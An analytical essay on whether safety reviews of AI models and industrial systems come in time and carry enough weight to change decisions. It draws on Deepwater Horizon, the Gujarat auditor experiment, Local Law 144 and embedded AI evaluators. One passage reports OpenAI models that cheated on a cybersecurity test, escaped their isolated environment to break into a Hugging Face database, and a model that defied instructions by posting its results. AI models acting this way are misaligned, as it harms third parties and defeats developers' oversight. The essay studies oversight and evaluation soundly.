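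Published reports on AI models often omit much of what readers need. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested but only 0.56 on the assumptions behind the tests. The paper proposes a reporting template with six headings: the auditors, the scope, the method, access, the integrity of the process, and review. The decision that the evaluation should inform is not one of the six, so even a reader with a completed template might have to ask about it separately.

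### A cement test that finished too late

The cement tests for the Deepwater Horizon's well are a clear case of a result arriving too late for BP to use. The contractor Halliburton tested a foam cement in February and April 2010. Fred Bartlit, chief investigative counsel to the national commission on the spill, wrote to the commissioners that only the last of four tests showed the mixture would hold. The Lawrence Journal-World's *Tests warned of cement troubles before BP oil well blowout in Gulf* reports that, according to his letter, BP did not have this result before the crew pumped the cement, and Halliburton may not have had it either. Rae and Alexander state more firmly that the laboratory had not finished the test by then.

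The laboratory's result therefore could not have changed the decision to pump the cement. A failing result that arrived late might still have helped with a different decision, by making the crew more suspicious of the pressure readings that they explained away on 20 April.

Halliburton disputed much of this account. In a statement reported by the Los Angeles Times (2010), the company said its February tests were on a different mixture, and that its first April test was irrelevant because the laboratory had used the wrong amount of cement blend. Its second April test used the agreed mixture and found it stable. BP then changed the mixture, and Halliburton acknowledged that it never tested the final version for stability.

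This defence doesn't solve the problem. In Bartlit's account, the good result probably came too late, and in Halliburton's, it was for a different cement. In both accounts, the people who decided to pump had no passing result for the mixture they were about to use. An assessor should therefore check which version a test covered as well as when it finished.

The two sides also disagreed about how long such a test takes. In a January 2011 statement (gCaptain, 2011), Halliburton rejected the commission's conclusion that a foam stability test normally requires 48 hours. A Halliburton official quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Halliburton officials defend Macondo well's cement job* described a sample that the laboratory had cured for 48 hours. The assessor only needs to compare when the test ended with when pumping began, which doesn't require settling this disagreement. Requiring a named person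 to sign for the result before pumping began would have forced that comparison beforehand.

### What a review is worth to the decision

A review's findings can arrive in time and still be too weak to justify changing the decision. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is the expected value of the outcome when deciding after the review minus its expected value when deciding without it.

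Suppose a launch gains 10 units if the system is sound and loses 100 if it is defective, while not launching gives 0. The chance of a defect is 5%. Launching without a review is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5 on average, so an owner who knows nothing more will launch.

Now suppose a review flags 60% of defective systems and 10% of sound ones. If the owner holds back every flagged system, the sound systems that get through add 0.95 × 0.90 × 10 = 8.55 to the average, and the defective ones subtract 0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2. The average rises to 6.55, so the review is worth 2.05.

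If the review catches only 15% of defects, an owner who follows it gets 8.55 − 4.25 = 4.30, less than with no review. A flag raises the chance of a defect from 5% to about 7%, but launching is still the better choice unless that chance exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. A rational owner would launch with or without a flag, so the review is worth nothing.

Write *d* for the chance of a defect, *G* for the gain from a sound launch and *L* for the loss from a defective one, and keep *a* and *b* for the detection and false-alarm rates. Where launching is the better choice without a review, and reviewers flag defective systems at least as often as sound ones, the value is

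$$V = \max\bigl(0,\; d\,a\,L - (1-d)\,b\,G\bigr).$$

The first term is the loss the owner avoids by holding back flagged systems that are defective. The second is the gain the owner gives up when the flag is a false alarm.

| Defects caught | False alarms | Chance of a defect after a flag | Best response to a flag | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 24% | Hold | 2.05 |
| 15% | 10% | 7% | Launch | 0 |
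| 15% | 2% | 28% | Hold | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | Hold | 5.00 |

With false alarms at 10%, the review has to catch more than 19% of defects before it is worth anything. Reducing false alarms can make a weak review worth something, as in the third row. All these values depend on the owner responding sensibly to a flag. If the owner launches regardless, the average stays at 4.5 and even the perfect review is worth nothing.

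Owners who launch after a flag may be acting rationally, because they may not bear the whole loss. Suppose the company would bear 20 of the 100 units of loss and patients would bear the rest. After a flag from the 60% review, the company expects to gain 0.76 × 10 − 0.24 × 20 = 2.8 from launching, so it launches. With patients' losses included, the expected value of the same launch is −16.4. The review could have prevented a good deal of harm, but the company had no financial reason to act on it. It is therefore worth finding out who would bear the losses from an accident, as well as who signs the approval.

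A review can also catch too few defects to justify a launch. If the chance of a defect is 20%, launching without a review is worth −12, so the owner should hold by default. After a clean result from the review that catches 60% of defects, launching is still worth slightly less than zero, so the owner should still hold. With a review that catches 90% of defects, a policy of launching only after a clean result is worth 5.2. People who treat a clean result as permission to launch are therefore relying on the review's detection rate, even if they have never estimated it.

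That estimate is hard to get for advanced AI models. Alignment assessments look for unwanted aims and behaviour in a model. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, argues that claims that these assessments are reliable are not strongly supported by either current capability tests or auditing games, in which auditors search for a flaw that others have planted in a model. Anthropic concludes from its own assessment that its model Mythos Preview probably has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but is only "moderately confident" of this. Nobody can judge whether a test should change a release decision without knowing whether it catches 60% of defects or 15%.

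The calculation covers only one decision with two options, whereas a real owner can also restrict the system or fix it and test again. It also leaves out the anticipatory effect and whatever the organisation learns for its next product.

### Testing only the final version of an AI model

Before an AI developer decides whether to release a model, it has already decided to begin training it, to continue after seeing how it behaves, and to let its own staff and software use it. A test of the finished model can inform the release decision but comes too late to change the earlier ones. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that testing the final version therefore misses the chance to deal with risks from training and internal use.

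METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, had taken a similar position in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). METR said that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks, and is probably necessary, but it did not think such testing was enough. It held that training a model is much less reversible than using it internally or releasing it. A company can switch off a public service but can't recall a stolen copy of the model.

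Two incidents in July 2026 illustrate the point. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI models without their usual safeguards cheated on a cybersecurity test. They escaped from the company's isolated environment and broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools. A separate, unreleased OpenAI model ignored instructions to keep its test results private and posted them publicly online. A review scheduled for the week before release would have come after both incidents.

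Internal use may also matter more over time. Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them, because those companies can use them to speed up their own research while avoiding outside oversight. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that external assurance still largely left out the risks of internal use before release.

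Apollo Research's remedy is to let outsiders examine training while it is under way. It is particularly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, but argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that specialist evaluators could spread those skills across many developers. An outsider could also inspect confidential material and publish only a conclusion. Apollo says this works only if such assessments become normal practice rather than a special arrangement with one willing company. Apollo would be among the firms doing the work, but that doesn't affect the argument about dates.

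Earlier tests don't replace the final one, because later training can change how a model behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute recommends testing at intervals throughout a system's life, including when a model overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks during training, when a developer adds a tool such as web search, and when advances elsewhere give users new ways to draw abilities out of a model. Testing at these points tracks changes in risk more closely than testing on a launch schedule.

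A test during training still needs to be tied to a decision. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company tracks signs of misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, during training. OpenAI reports that these signals inform decisions about whether to continue or modify the training. "Inform" may mean only that someone looked at the results, so an assessor would want to know what number or kind of warning stops a run, who can stop it, and whether anyone wrote this down before the run began.

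NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that developers who discover undesirable behaviour might disclose it or postpone a release. If disclosure is their only option, the evaluation can change the published documents but not whether the model is released. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a more useful arrangement, in which developers test, fix what they find and test again before making that decision.

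Transluce, one of four outside organisations that OpenAI has brought in under negotiated terms of access, plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for the public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). Such a study would need records of what OpenAI's decision makers believed before they saw the results, as well as the final approval.

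### What assurance levels add

Even timely external reviews differ greatly in how much they can establish. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe these differences. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they accept less without verification and examine the whole organisation.

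AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI, the most capable systems available. They propose AAL-2, which gives auditors more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not consider AAL-3 or AAL-4 feasible yet.

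The levels describe how far a reader can trust the findings. They don't guarantee that the findings could have changed the decision, because auditors could in principle complete an AAL-4 audit a week after the launch.

The wider proposal partly closes this gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use and how a company makes safety decisions, with access to governance records and staff. They also want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. A passing result for one version of a model would then not carry over to the next by default. People at the Macondo well might have assumed that a result for the cement carried over in this way.

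A company's internal auditors could check the second link too. Gomez and colleagues separate audits of the model from audits of governance. Governance audits cover release gates (the points at which a project needs permission to continue), the routes for raising concerns, and the controls on overriding a decision. Gomez and colleagues reason, without having measured it, that these audits cost less, interfere less with releases and stay valid for longer, because decision rights change more slowly than models. But a governance audit can't detect a dangerous model, so a company would still need technical testing.

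### When the developer changes the stopping point

Organisations sometimes have good reason to revise a threshold, for example if a test turns out to measure the wrong thing. An assessor should compare the date of the revision with the date of the results. If the revision came first and the organisation recorded its reasons, the result still measures the system against a standard fixed in advance. If the revision came after a bad result, or just before a launch that would have breached the old threshold, the assessor should examine the reasons much more closely.

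In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement eight days before releasing a model that had to meet it. The company said it had complied throughout, but outsiders could not tell from the public documents why it had made the change.

The larger change was that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 left it out. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

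Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer pauses while less careful rivals continue, the rivals set the pace and the careful developer loses influence over what happens next. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a version of this argument in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (TIME, 2026). Chris Painter of METR told TIME he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment that triggers a warning.

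The worked example can include Anthropic's argument. There, holding a system back is worth 0, but the value may be negative if holding back lets a more dangerous rival take the lead. After a flag from the 60% review, launching is worth −16.4, so an owner who values holding back at −20 will launch despite the flag. That reasoning is valid if the −20 is right, but testing the model cannot verify that figure, and the company estimating it wants to launch.

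Under the new rule, a finding of inadequate safeguards leads to a pause only if Anthropic is also well ahead of its competitors, which safety reviewers don't control. Reviews can still affect which safeguards Anthropic adds or how widely it releases a model. An assessor should judge reviews against those decisions rather than assume that a bad result would stop development.

Other promises have weakened too. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI's terms for outside assessors fall short of what its chief executive pledged two months earlier. A voluntary commitment is evidence of what a developer intended when it made the promise, so the assessor needs to know which version was in force on the day of the decision and who could have changed it.

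A developer can act on a worrying evaluation result without being legally required to. OpenAI, for example, pulled back the unreleased model that had posted its own test results, as Transformer reports. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* therefore goes too far when it contends that evaluations make sense only where regulations require a response to them. It draws on Apollo Research's own account of how auditing reduces risk, which assumes that regulations require both independent audits and action after a worrying result, and it argues that regulations requiring such action do not exist. The essay is right that a requirement to audit does not oblige developers to act on the results.

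### A law that requires an audit but no action

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, meets the first of those two assumptions but not the second. Although the law concerns discrimination in hiring and promotion rather than physical danger, it is one of the few cases where a government has required independent audits of automated systems and researchers have studied what followed.

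An employer may use certain kinds of automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.5. In many American employment cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination.

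Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can keep using it without repairing it, as long as the employer publishes the ratio and sends the notices. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a poor published ratio might help a rejected candidate to sue. That risk gives employers some reason to fix a biased tool, but also a reason not to publish the ratio.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An outsider can't distinguish an employer that uses no covered tool from one that uses a covered tool and discloses nothing. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

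Nearly all the audits researchers located reported ratios above 0.8. Employers may have repaired their tools before the audit, or the tools may have been fair from the start. Employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not cover them. The published audits don't show which of these explanations are right, because employers chose whether to publish.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a later audit by the New York State Comptroller, reports that the city department responsible for enforcement reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also placed test calls to the city's complaints line, and operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

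Both studies mainly examine whether employers publish what they should. Better enforcement could improve that considerably, but no result would require an employer to stop using a tool. Even if every employer in the city had complied, one with an impact ratio of 0.5 could have kept using the same tool without breaking Local Law 144.

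## Checking who pays, appoints and controls the reviewer

Employers covered by New York's Local Law 144 hire and pay the auditors who check their software for bias. Companies hire their financial auditors in much the same way, and many food producers and timber firms hire their own certifiers. A reviewer who hopes for the client's business next year has a reason to be lenient. Reviewers also have reputations and professional standards to maintain, so this incentive alone doesn't show how often they are lenient.

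### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the terms for auditors at some plants but not others (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required a yearly environmental audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired an audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. On paper, the scheme had sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate.

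Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. So some auditors were presumably not taking the readings they reported. The regulator thought the audits useless for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry had gone to court to have the scheme scrapped, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on the reports.

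The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and the researchers picked about half at random for the new terms. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings, arriving unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

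To see how auditors behaved under the old terms, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of the other plants, without warning the auditors that they might. At those plants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a wide margin would have attracted more attention. The 29% is a share of all readings, including those from plants that did comply, so the auditors must have hidden a larger share of the actual violations.

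The new terms cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked at both kinds of plant at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year), and these firms reported more truthfully at the plants where they worked under the new terms. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Engineers measured pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audit visits and found that it was also lower under the new terms, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit and could order a plant's electricity cut off. Truthful auditors probably would not have reduced emissions without a regulator willing to punish.

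### Which part of the treatment worked

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher fee and the repeat checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus itself helped in the second year. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant can undo the effect of a higher fee by paying the auditor on the side. Repeat checks are a weak threat while auditors can still win customers by being known as lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to cover the sampling.

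A rough inequality helps to keep these incentives apart. Suppose a false pass saves the auditor *S* in work not done. An honest bad report would lose the client with probability *k*, and with the client the future fees *F*. Someone exposes a false pass with probability *c*, and exposure costs the auditor *D*. An auditor who cared only about money would file the false pass whenever

$$kF + S > cD.$$

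Random assignment brings *k* close to zero, and repeat checks raise *c*. The bonus raises *D*, but apparently not by enough to make auditors measure honestly on its own. Auditors in the most accurate half earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than those in the least accurate quarter, but doing the work properly cost an estimated 26,000 rupees in travel, sampling and analysis. So auditors who measured honestly probably also feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme.

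Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries or countries. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second team can measure emissions from the same outlet ten days later. It is harder to repeat a judgement about the safety of a new aircraft or AI model.

### Credit ratings and company audits

Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid agencies to rate the packages, many of which received AAA, the safest rating. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank whose package didn't get the rating it wanted would take its business to a more compliant agency. In the inequality, *k* was high. The government certified the agencies, but Scholl argues that the penalties for inaccurate ratings were about a decade away and never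 large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

Accounts of the crisis written afterwards have the same hindsight problem as the accident reports, so comparisons between raters are more useful. Duflo and colleagues cite two. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team that dealt with business. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, which is harder to explain by differences in the agencies' methods alone. Neither study assigned raters at random.

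The worst recent American case in company auditing involved a firm that recorded much of its work without doing it. In May 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and documented planning meetings that never took place. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and its owner $2 million, and the SEC permanently barred both from practising before it.

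An assessor who checked a BF Borgers file for evidence of a planning meeting would have found it. The reviewer writes the file, so a suspicious assessor needs evidence the reviewer didn't produce, such as the client's calendar or the recollections of the people who supposedly attended. The engineers in Gujarat had such evidence because they took new samples instead of checking the auditors' paperwork.

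Fabrication on that scale is rare, as far as anyone knows, but inadequate work is more common. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In its 2024 inspections, it found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it examined, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest firms, the share was 20%, down from 26%.

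A "deficiency" of this kind means that the auditors signed their opinion without enough suitable evidence to support it. The accounts may still be right, and auditors who do the missing work later may reach the same opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, and examine only parts of each one, so 39% isn't an estimate for audits in general. An audit with no reported deficiency may still have problems in the parts nobody inspected. Even so, qualified firms often sign opinions with less evidence than their profession requires. We can't tell from these figures whether client payment causes the deficiencies, because clients pay nearly all of these auditors.

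### How far reputation and liability discipline paid reviewers

Defenders of client payment reply that an auditor sells credibility. A client gains nothing from an auditor whom lenders don't trust, and an auditor who signs false accounts may be sued. In the inequality, they are claiming that *D* outweighs everything else.

There is evidence that auditors lose clients when their reputations suffer. Scholl, who is sceptical of paid auditors, acknowledges that clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, the accountants for the energy company Enron, after Enron's fraud came out. Andersen also faced criminal charges and lawsuits, so we can't tell how much of its collapse was due to reputation. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, studied a case in Japan, where litigation against auditors played almost no role. About a quarter of the clients of ChuoAoyama, one of the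 country's largest audit firms, left after the regulator suspended it over a failed audit. Large clients were more likely to leave, which fits the idea that they had been paying for the firm's reputation.

In both cases clients left after a public scandal. An auditor's reputation suffers only from failures that come to light, and in Gujarat hardly anyone was checking. A reputation for leniency can also attract business, because the customers who choose the auditor may want it. Whether concern for reputation keeps an auditor strict depends on who relies on the report. Investors lose money on false accounts, so they have some reason to insist on a strict auditor, whereas people living downstream from a textile plant have no say in which auditor the plant hires.

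Penalties can also be small. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. An assessor who hears that a reviewer "has its reputation to think of" should ask who would learn of a bad review, how, and how soon.

### What OpenAI's evaluators may see and publish

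On 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its models, records and staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, and their terms differ a good deal.

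| Evaluator | What it will examine | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods only; staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities, but within one training run and agreed access |
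| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", not further defined; reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. As Mowshowitz quotes them, Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

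These terms protect Apollo's conclusion better than its evidence, so a reader may learn that Apollo found a problem without seeing why it thinks so. They are still an improvement on earlier terms. When METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about it, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of that post.

Access to staff is the weakest part. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which follows a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That employee would therefore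 be unable to report a concern to Apollo without OpenAI knowing. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally.

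Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the research teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its adjectives with some care, but its account of the restrictions comes largely from the evaluators' own announcements. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

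Goodfire's role is different enough that it probably shouldn't count as a review of OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An engineer who helps debug a training run is poorly placed to tell outsiders whether the run was safe, even though such work may well make the models safer.

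### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's first appointment, on 18 September, was the consulting company Accenture, which will test models and safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic has said funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, an arrangement close to the one the researchers set up in Gujarat.

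Accenture also sells Anthropic's products. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* describes a multiyear partnership, agreed the year before, to train 30,000 people on Anthropic's Claude so they could help clients adopt it. Accenture has since launched a security product that runs on Claude. A harsh report could therefore cost Accenture more than an evaluation fee. Accenture works for several AI companies and is large enough to survive losing one partner, but the managers who run the partnership may be less willing to risk it.

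On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published a letter that would have ruled the appointment out. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
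- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. The company may redact only for a limited time and on narrow grounds.
- The company should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a dispute.
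- Access should match that of the company's own highly privileged staff, including candid one-to-one conversations.

Several signatories lead or work for organisations that carry out such evaluations, including Transluce and METR, so they have an interest in the terms. Their list also leaves out the first element of the Gujarat treatment, so a company could still choose its own evaluators from those who meet the conditions. It could pick the friendliest of several independent groups, which could make the published results milder than average even if no group lied.

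METR's agreement with Anthropic comes much closer to the letter. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

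These terms don't apply to everyone Anthropic calls an evaluator. The company is developing three tiers of access, and organisations in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. An assessor who reads that Anthropic has "independent evaluators" should therefore find out which tier the evaluator that wrote the report is in.

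METR says it accepts no payment for its assessments, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that companies have given it access and free use of their models. A company therefore has no fee to withhold, but it can still refuse to renew METR's access. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

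### The October dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment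 to safety* (2026) reports that he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI gives a different account. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the statement, in which OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to admitting outside evaluators. OpenAI did not specify the breach, as Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes.

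Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't disclose without making the breach worse, or the stated grounds may have been a pretext, as the researchers say. The effect on other employees depends only partly on the answer, because they all now know that colleagues who worked closely with an outside evaluator lost their jobs in a dispute over what they had passed on. The three researchers say that this has had a chilling effect. Nobody has measured it, but a cautious employee might well decide to say less. Written rules about what employees may tell an evaluator would protect them, and would also let the company show which rule someone had broken.

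### Who chooses under the accord and under the law

OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's part as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and a bad report has no legal consequence under it. So far the companies have chosen their own evaluators.

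The penalties in a safety law may not depend on what a review finds. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Act does not require an independent audit, and it leaves the choice of any evaluator to the developer. A developer could publish an alarming assessment and still release the model without violating the Act, unless it broke its own published safety framework.

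### The dispute over licensed private verifiers

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes that the government set outcome-based safety standards and license independent private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those certified by a licensed organisation would gain partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence.

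Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices. Competition is meant to push verifiers to develop better tests. Private specialists can probably also change their methods faster than a regulator can rewrite its rules, which is a serious advantage when the systems change every few months.

Scholl thinks the verifiers would repeat the history of the rating agencies. Developers would choose whichever verifier was quickest and cheapest, and a verifier that demanded more than the legal minimum would lose business. Buyers might not object, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people. He says that random assignment was part of the remedy discussed for rating agencies, but that it would destroy the competition Fathom relies on.

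| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old terms | The plant | Possible fine or closure, though the regulator rarely relied on audits |
| Gujarat, new terms | The researchers, at random | The same penalties, with more reliable readings |
| New York's Local Law 144 | The employer | Publication |
| White House accord | The company | No legal consequence |
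| Fathom's proposal | The developer, from a licensed list | No certificate, so no protection from lawsuits |

The Gujarat evidence supports Scholl's view on licensing. Auditors there needed a certificate from the regulator and could lose it for false reports, but they filed false reports anyway. The evidence gives less support to his view that random assignment leaves verifiers with nothing to compete over. In the second year of the experiment, auditors had no say in which plants they audited but earned more if their readings were accurate. Verifiers could likewise compete for accuracy payments or for a larger share of assignments.

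A verifier's accuracy is much harder to measure for an AI model than for a factory's emissions. A regulator could have a second team repeat some tests, or plant known flaws and see which verifiers find them, but both methods cover only the dangers someone has thought to test for. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms to assign, while far fewer organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models. Choosing randomly from a handful of them gives less protection if most hope to work with the same few developers.

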